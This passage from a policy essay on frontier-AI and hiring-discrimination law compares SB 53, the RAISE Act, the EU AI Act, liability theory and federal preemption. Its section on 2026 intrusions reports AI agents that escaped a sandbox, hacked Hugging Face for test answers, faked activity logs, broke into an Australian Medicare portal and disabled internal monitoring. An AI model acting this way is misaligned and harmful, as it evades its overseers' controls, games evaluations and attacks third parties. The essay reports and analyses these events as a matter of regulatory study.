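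But the guide also shows that California still has much to decide, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to build up independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are large gaps for a law built on verification. The criticism carries some extra weight because it comes from sympathetic writers. Scott Singer, the guide's lead writer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, and Cuéllar, who co-led that report and has since joined Anthropic, also contributed to the guide.

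Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that, without audits, California would have to enforce the law through press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right about the content of companies' claims, because the Act doesn't give any state agency the power to run its own tests on a model, as the EU's AI Office can. It is less true of missing documents. Only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million, so anyone can check whether they have published a framework, whereas nobody knows which employers New York City's audit law covers.

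Defenders of SB 53 can answer that a stricter bill might not have become law. The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), but SB 1047 had also passed both houses before the governor vetoed it. After that, a bill that followed the advice of his own working group had a much better chance, and even a weak law let the attorney general enforce companies' published promises, which had previously been voluntary.

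That defence explains why SB 53 has no release ban better than it explains why it has no audits. The working group had recommended third-party evaluation, so requiring audits was consistent with the advice Newsom had asked for. Illinois enacted an audit requirement within ten months of SB 53. However, it had the advantage of going third, after companies had accepted the rest of the template, and its first audits are more than a year away.

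The claim that SB 53 produces evidence is also hard to check so far, because most of the new evidence is confidential. The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but not the summaries on internal use or individual incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report yearly to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' disclosures. These yearly reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so a reader may learn how many incidents there were but not which laboratory's published claims they contradict.

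## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 as a test of the frontier laws

SB 53 had been in force for less than six months when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI had given the agent a research task and hadn't asked it to hack anything. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The rules requiring developers to report serious incidents barely covered these attacks, which look like the events legislators had in mind when they wrote the rules.

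### The two intrusions

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

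The Australian case started with a question about medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read aggregate statistics and internal file names. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

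| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July, by its own account | By 12 August |
| Authorities learned of it | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| Public learned of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack but didn't know whose agents had carried it out, and neither did OpenAI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

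Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct the delay in discovering and reporting the Australian breach. Nobody noticed the breach for about eight weeks. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before emailing an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay, though the government added to it.

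### Reportable incidents in the three laws

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (its adjustable values), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

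| Law | Reportable incident | Deadline | In force in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours | No, starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Yes |

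Nobody died or was injured in either intrusion, so in California only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face attack against each condition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They were unsure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

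The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI much, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the main obstacle to requiring a report. Arnold and Llerena think that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries is too far removed from mass casualties to meet it. One could argue that it does, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. But both readings are defensible, so a developer that preferred not to report could rely on Arnold and Llerena's. It would also have to decide within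 15 days, before most of the facts were known.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because the agent got around the portal's controls and nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI. If the law had applied, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The report would have gone to an office in California, and SB 53 imposes no duty to tell the organisation that the agent attacked.

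European law is somewhat broader because it has no threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. The Hugging Face attack could qualify if it exposed personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, goes further and calls for a first report within five days when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. For the Medicare breach, the deadline would have been no later than 17 August, though OpenAI could argue that a low-impact breach in Australia was neither serious nor a European matter. The Commission has said OpenAI and Anthropic filed incident reports, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI met these deadlines.

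SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, which must address the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. If OpenAI promised monitoring that it didn't carry out, it broke the law whether or not it had to report the attack. Outsiders would need its internal records to check whether it did the monitoring.

A later episode fits the fourth category better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents were acting against the developer's own monitoring, apparently outside any evaluation. Whether OpenAI filed a report with the state is confidential.

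### What regulators and companies did

Most of the official response came through powers that don't depend on incident reports. The European Commission used its general power to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) warns that such investigations can take years and reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

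In Sydney, a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had held back because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. That is the best argument for mandatory reporting from either case. Hugging Face detected the attack on it and could raise the alarm itself, but a victim that doesn't notice an attack depends entirely on the developer to report it.

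Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. The company had already begun notifying governments faster, telling New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI volunteered much more about the Hugging Face intrusion than SB 53 would have required. Companies filing California's form give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and commissioned a 91-page analysis from two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside researchers to events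 between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and OpenAI admitted that it had missed warning signs for weeks. The independent analysis therefore left out most of the period in which OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

Other developers' conduct is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations, and Meta also disclosed a breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice one, or kept quiet about one. Researchers faced the same uncertainty about New York employers that had published no bias audit.

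### What the intrusions add to the evidence

Before 2026, autonomous attacks on outside organisations happened mainly in testers' simulations. Now one has happened against real networks, and the developer's containment failed at the same time. AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do when testers ask it to attack, so they can show that a model is capable of such an attack but not that the developer's containment would fail.

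The harm was tiny by the statutes' standards. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". Even if the July attack had cost Hugging Face $10 million, that would be 1 per cent of SB 53's damage threshold. A hundred small intrusions are not equivalent to one that shuts down a hospital, and neither case shows how often such an intrusion would grow into a disaster.

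California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and OpenAI's review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs. These figures give a rough idea of how rare such failures can be in a large developer's records. If both describe the same runs, and "billions" means two billion, OpenAI lost control of agents about once in 25 million runs. By the rule of three, a developer would need 75 million runs without a failure to show that its rate was lower than that. No ordinary pre-release test is that large, but at a rate of one in 25 million, a company running billions of agents would see dozens of failures.

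This figure is very rough. OpenAI may have missed some incidents, and the rate is surely higher for agents with hacking tasks and no filters. The runs weren't independent, since hundreds of agents joined a single attack. But the figure suggests that monitoring agents during training and internal use may reveal more than another round of tests.

Some experts, including Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, dispute the description of the agents as "rogue". Khlaaf argues that the label confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function, the rule that scores a model's performance. According to her comments in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the system was doing a task it had been directed and given access to do. Her point is a useful correction to talk of machines rebelling. The distinction matters less to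 Hugging Face, which had to deal with the intrusion whatever its cause, than to anyone applying a law that depends on whether a model "deceived" its developer.

### Early legislation or existing law

People who wanted frontier laws early see the intrusions as a vindication. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that researchers had warned of such incidents for years and that others had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical. The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws also called the attack a warning shot, and in September they asked the laboratories to agree on a safety pact with independent verification.

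The events support the decision to legislate early better than they support the resulting laws. SB 53 did not clearly require a report of either intrusion, because it makes actual harm a condition for most reports. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has a point, since the bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or when a developer's controls failed critically. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

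Others can reply that older laws were enough. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

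Computer-crime law fits the intrusions less well than consumer law does. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that Act punishes intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face, and prosecutors can't charge a model. Bonta's claims, like disparate-impact claims, avoid the problem of proving intent because they concern what the company told the public and the danger it created.

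Bonta is seeking small fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, OpenAI's operating company would owe $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI says it spends each day reviewing its agents' records. A court might count violations very differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Detrow and Myrow that the suit's main benefits could be an order for better monitoring and a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI could prevent the fuller account by settling.

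Existing law gave California a way to act, but the action came about four months after OpenAI had publicly identified itself as the source of the attack. It didn't help Australia during the weeks when OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government didn't. Bonta doesn't treat the older laws as sufficient, and in September he joined other attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

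OpenAI has proposed that SB 53 require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, without requiring proof of deception or a risk of mass death.

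Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities or exposes a security failure. This broad test would produce more reports, many about minor incidents, but each could be short. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because a state office can't tell from a date and a brief description whether an escape is harmless or the start of a serious one.

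## Why the two kinds of harm call for different tools

California could sue OpenAI in November 2026 because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own, and the company could afford to pay. After an attack that killed thousands of people, the state might have none of these advantages. In a hiring case, the defendant can usually afford to pay, but a rejected applicant seldom knows that software scored her. Differences like these affect whether lawsuits or regulation will work better, and whom a regulation should bind.

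### Frequency, size and reversibility

Employers use hiring software every day, so a legislature that writes a bad rule for it can find out fairly soon. In New York, the State Comptroller had enough evidence after two years of enforcement to show what the city was doing wrong. No frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, and a legislature can't wait for several catastrophes before adjusting its rule.

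In the example with 700 applicants, about ten women lost an interview. If each lost $3,000 in expected earnings, the employer did $30,000 of damage, and it would take more than 33,000 such employers to reach the billion dollars in SB 53's definition. Harm on that scale is conceivable because many employers can rent the same model.

An employer whose hiring software wrongly rejected women can undo much of the harm by interviewing them a month later or paying them. This doesn't always work, because a 60-year-old who spends a year out of work may never get back into her trade. But no payment helps a patient who died when the hospital's computers failed, and an epidemic keeps spreading after investigators have found its source.

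### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell gives four factors for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. He concludes that societies mostly choose sensibly, leaving typical accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

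The case for lawsuits starts from a simple model, which Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out. A company spends x on precautions, an accident then has probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. Society wants the lowest total cost:

total cost = x + p(x) × h

If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, its total costs are the same as society's, so it will choose the right precautions without an official telling it what to do.

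Liability gives a company too little reason to take precautions when the harm it could cause exceeds what it owns. Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in assets could cause a disaster costing $20 billion. A precaution costing $5 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, saving society an expected $10 million a year. But the laboratory can't lose more than $2 billion, so its own expected saving is only $1 million a year, less than the precaution costs. Larger fines wouldn't change this. Insurance could supply some of the money, though Shavell expects insurers who can't observe a company's precautions to sell only partial cover. Most hiring claims don't raise this problem, because an employer or a large vendor can usually pay them.

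Hiring discrimination is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. If a wrongdoer has to pay for a harm h with probability q, damages of h ÷ q restore its incentive to be careful. If only one in 50 of the women who lose $3,000 won compensation, each award would have to be $150,000. After a catastrophe, plenty of people would be willing to sue, but they might not be able to prove who was responsible. A criminal could have used several models, and Hugging Face at first had no idea whose agents had attacked it. Multiplying the damages would also be pointless if the laboratory couldn't afford to pay for the original harm.

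Knowledge is the least straightforward of the four factors. Shavell thinks lawsuits have an advantage when victims naturally see how the harm came about, as a pedestrian does when a car hits her. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, while the evidence of any pattern of discrimination is in the employer's or vendor's records. So discrimination law needs some regulation to make lawsuits possible, such as a duty to keep records or to tell applicants about the hiring software.

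Developers know more about their models than officials do, so a regulator that writes detailed rules will probably set the wrong standard. But courts would struggle too. To decide how much care was enough in a negligence case, a court needs at least a rough idea of how likely the harm was, which nobody can supply for a catastrophe. Strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was, avoids that calculation but depends on the company having the money. A duty to investigate and disclose, as in California and the EU, is a reasonable response because it makes the best-informed party share what it knows.

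Lawsuits have administrative costs only when someone has suffered harm, while regulation costs something every year. Even so, Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more to administer for every dollar that victims receive. Inspecting every employer that uses hiring software would probably cost more than lawsuits do. Supervising the few companies at the frontier is much cheaper than inspecting all those employers.

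| Factor | Hiring discrimination | Catastrophe from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Employers and vendors hold the records; favours lawsuits backed by record-keeping duties | Developers know most, but not enough; favours duties to test and disclose |
| Ability to pay | Usually sufficient; favours lawsuits | Probably insufficient; favours regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Low, because few applicants know what happened; favours notices and public enforcement | Victims would sue but might not prove the cause; favours regulation |
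| Administrative cost | Very many employers; favours lawsuits | Few developers; regulation is affordable |

Neither kind of harm calls for one tool alone. Shavell's earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), argued that it is generally best to use both. Liability remains useful against a frontier developer for harms it can afford to pay for, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The framework is also limited for discrimination, because it treats the harm as a loss to minimise. Many people think an employer that rejects women because they are women does wrong even if the women find better jobs the next day.

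### Rules for uses, models or companies

A regulation can apply to a use of AI, to a model or to a company. New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools applies to a use, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 training operations applies to a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should mainly apply to companies.

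They object to rules on how AI is used partly because such rules reach so many people. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, which required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs. Social media algorithms choose who sees a job advertisement, so the bill might have required an assessment from an employer that simply posted one. This is less absurd than they suggest, because an algorithm that shows a vacancy only to men excludes women before anyone has applied. The EU deliberately put the targeting of job advertisements on its high-risk list. Their objection is stronger as a complaint about paperwork for small firms. They also accept that assessments may be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims, and using AI to rank 700 CVs is much closer to those decisions than to posting an advertisement.

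The case against use-based rules is stronger for catastrophic risk. A model may become deceptive during training, and the businesses that later rent it have little chance of noticing and could be harmed by it themselves. Making the dentist from the earlier example responsible for detecting a deceptive model would achieve nothing.

A rule on models avoids this, but legislators then have to define which models it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that even a count of training operations leaves awkward choices. The law has to specify whether to include the computing spent on a failed training run that the developer abandoned and restarted, or on using one model to write training data for another. Two states with the same threshold could choose differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not the other. Legislators could instead cover models that have a dangerous capability,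 but then a developer that never tested for the capability might stay outside the law.

Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. An employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal its training methods. The intrusions of 2026 involved failures in OpenAI's containment and monitoring that a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

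Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI laboratories are more like banks than drug makers. Officials can regulate a drug by approving the product, because nothing its maker does after shipping it normally makes it more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail, so officials supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI, and their illustrative rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.

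A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few firms. If dangerous abilities spread, though, a small developer that spends $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, though they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The problem may arise soon, since Haigh of the NCSC expects that models with the hacking abilities of today's best ones will become free to download during 2027.

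A company-based rule would be nearly useless against hiring discrimination. A threshold of $1 billion in AI research spending would miss most employers and the smaller vendors, and an employer can discriminate without a research budget. For frontier AI, SB 53 already combines company-based and model-based rules. It uses training compute and revenue to decide who is covered, and many of its duties concern how the company manages risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested such combinations as a sensible intermediate step.

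### Correlated bias and accumulated harms

The division works less well when thousands of employers use one general model. Suppose a woman applies for ten jobs, at employers that each interview 6.7 per cent of women and 12.5 per cent of men. If the employers decide independently, half of all women in her position get no interview, compared with 26 per cent of men. If all ten use the same model, and it gives her CV the same result every time, 93 per cent of women get no interview and the other 7 per cent get ten. Each employer's impact ratio is 0.53 in both cases. The pymetrics records suggest that real labour markets lie between these extremes.

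A small employer might never notice the bias. If it has 40 male and 30 female applicants and interviews five men and two women, the gap has a z-score of only 0.8 and could easily be due to chance. Across 1,000 employers with the same result, the z-score would be about 25. Only the vendor could see this, by pooling its records. Pooling can also hide bias, as it did at pymetrics, so a careful vendor would examine both the pooled results and each position separately. If several vendors build on the same laboratory's model, each vendor sees only part of the effect. The laboratory may be the common cause, but it doesn't know who got interviews.

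So a rule on use isn't enough here, even though the harm is an ordinary injury to identifiable people. Somebody higher in the supply chain has to test the model and collect results from those who use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that if hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one AI system, an attack on it could disrupt organisations across the economy, even if the model has no dangerous abilities of its own. In both cases, an ordinary fault does large-scale harm because so many people depend on the same product.

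Small harms can also add up without any common failure that attracts attention. Suppose recruitment software often misreads employment dates, costing each of ten million applicants an average of $100. The losses total a billion dollars, but it isn't worth hiring a lawyer to recover $100. Shavell points out that a wrongdoer has no reason to take a precaution if suing would cost each victim more than she lost, even if the precaution might prevent all the harm at a hundredth of its cost. Class actions help, and so do fixed damages that victims can collect without proving a loss. The applicants suing Eightfold hope to get such damages under credit-reporting law. A regulator can also add up the losses and act for all the victims.

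Frontier laws mostly miss accumulated harm because they focus on single incidents. Legislators chose that focus, and the nature of AI doesn't require it. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who separates "decisive" existential risks from "accumulative" ones that build up through many smaller disruptions. Someone who takes accumulative risks seriously has more reason to care about ordinary AI failures, and less reason to treat preventing hiring discrimination and preventing catastrophe as rival aims.

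### Competition for attention

Critics of frontier regulation often say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and similar criticism in the *Washington Post*. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that attention should go to the real harm AI already does. Some critics add that talk of doom suits technology companies. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing problems.

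Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

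People who read about existential risk became more inclined to think AI could cause it, but they did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, headlines about existential risk even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

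The second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, fits the critics' view better. Headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (P = 0.051). In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42, at least among Americans.

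The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants came from a commercial survey panel. The researchers balanced it for gender and political ideology, but that doesn't make it representative of either country. Hoes and Gilardi also found that their original question about capability mixed up likelihood and impact, so they later asked about each separately. The ratings also don't show how a legislative committee with one free hearing would choose its subject, because a participant can raise every rating at once.

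*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising the public in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Campaigners for frontier laws may therefore need public anger about concrete harms. The blog essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's result to support its general view that one worry about AI seldom displaces another.

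The critics' argument is more convincing about legislators' and officials' time. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want frontier regulation, warn that attention and technical competence in government will be scarce for the foreseeable future. An engineer who spends a year testing models for hacking can't spend that year auditing recruitment software. But nobody has measured how far work on one aim reduces work on the other. The EU postponed its hiring rules but not its model rules, which looks like the outcome critics feared, though legislators cited missing standards and compliance costs. California has adopted rules for both aims.

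### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and state laws

The two aims could conflict more directly if Congress gave up state laws on one to get a federal law on the other. In 2025, a proposed ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decisions, which could have blocked both hiring and frontier rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

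On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a much narrower proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The discussion draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) quotes its central provision, which would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

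Trahan and Obernolte later moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. The likely effects differ by aim:

| Existing law | June 2026 draft | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's audits and Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects | Remain | Remain |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Employers' duties remain; developers' duties uncertain | Probably remains |
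| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Largely blocked for three years, with federal duties instead | Stricter provisions remain |
| General discrimination and consumer law | Remains | Remains |

The draft would therefore have done little to hiring law, and *Mobley v. Workday* could have continued. State laws that affect both building and using a system would be the difficult cases. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the line between the two is hard to draw if a law requires changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release. A court might strike down a state rule that made vendors test their ranking models for bias before selling them. In a letter reported in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the provision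 to attack state laws.

State hiring laws also face a challenge from the executive branch. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

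For catastrophic risk, the draft offered something substantial in return. Large developers would have had to pay a licensed outside organisation to check every six months whether they were complying and whether their precautions were adequate, which California doesn't require. Future of Privacy Forum also reports that the draft didn't make actual harm a condition for reporting an incident. That would probably have made an event like the Hugging Face attack easier to cover, although the draft left out the category for models that deceive their developers. The draft also dropped the condition that a catastrophe must come from a single incident, so a series of smaller attacks might have counted together.

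In return, New York and Illinois would have lost their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, because the draft allowed 15 days in most cases. Developers with revenue of $50 million or less would have had no frontier duties. The main federal duties would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress had not renewed them, the states would have had to take over again after three years of not enforcing their own laws.

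Industry groups want one national rule because differing state laws are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding these laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The complaint applies better to hiring laws than to frontier-model laws. New York City, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut each have different requirements for hiring, while the three frontier laws are nearly the same and few companies have to follow them.

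A better argument for a national frontier law is that a laboratory trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a disaster in Ohio could follow from a safety decision in San Francisco. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposes a three-year ban on state action because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

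The draft's progress gives some support to the worry about legislative time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to eight committees. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. By mid-September none of the package had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had also reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies.

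Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so she would have to reintroduce hers. Her version would override only weaker state laws, but she hasn't released the full text. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are weaker. That could be unclear if, for example, a state required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, while the federal law required audits but allowed 15 days for a report.

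## Whether to legislate before the risk can be measured

If Trahan reintroduces her bill in 2027, the new Congress will have to decide what to require of developers without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. This is the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early on weak evidence and too late on strong evidence. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the science of AI and to developers knowing things about their models that officials don't. Waiting may help fill the gaps in the science, but it won't make developers share what they know.

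Delay is also a problem because the best models improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. If a legislature waits for evidence of the risk before it starts work, its law will be late by at least that long.

### The price of waiting a year

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule against a danger that is real with probability q. If it passes the rule now and the danger is not real, companies waste an amount L before anyone repeals the rule. If it waits a year and the danger is real, the country suffers damage D that the rule would have prevented. A study that settles the question arrives during the year with probability e. If no study arrives, the legislature passes the rule anyway. Leaving aside what companies spend on a rule that turns out to be needed, waiting is cheaper on average if:

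e × (1 − q) × L > q × D

With some invented figures, the formula gives the probability of danger below which waiting makes sense:

| Rule | Waste if mistaken (L) | Damage prevented in the year if the danger is real (D) | Wait if q is below, with e = 50% | Wait if q is below, with e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing certain models | $2 billion | $1 billion | 50% | 9% |
| Duty to test and report | $20 million | $100 million | 9% | 1% |

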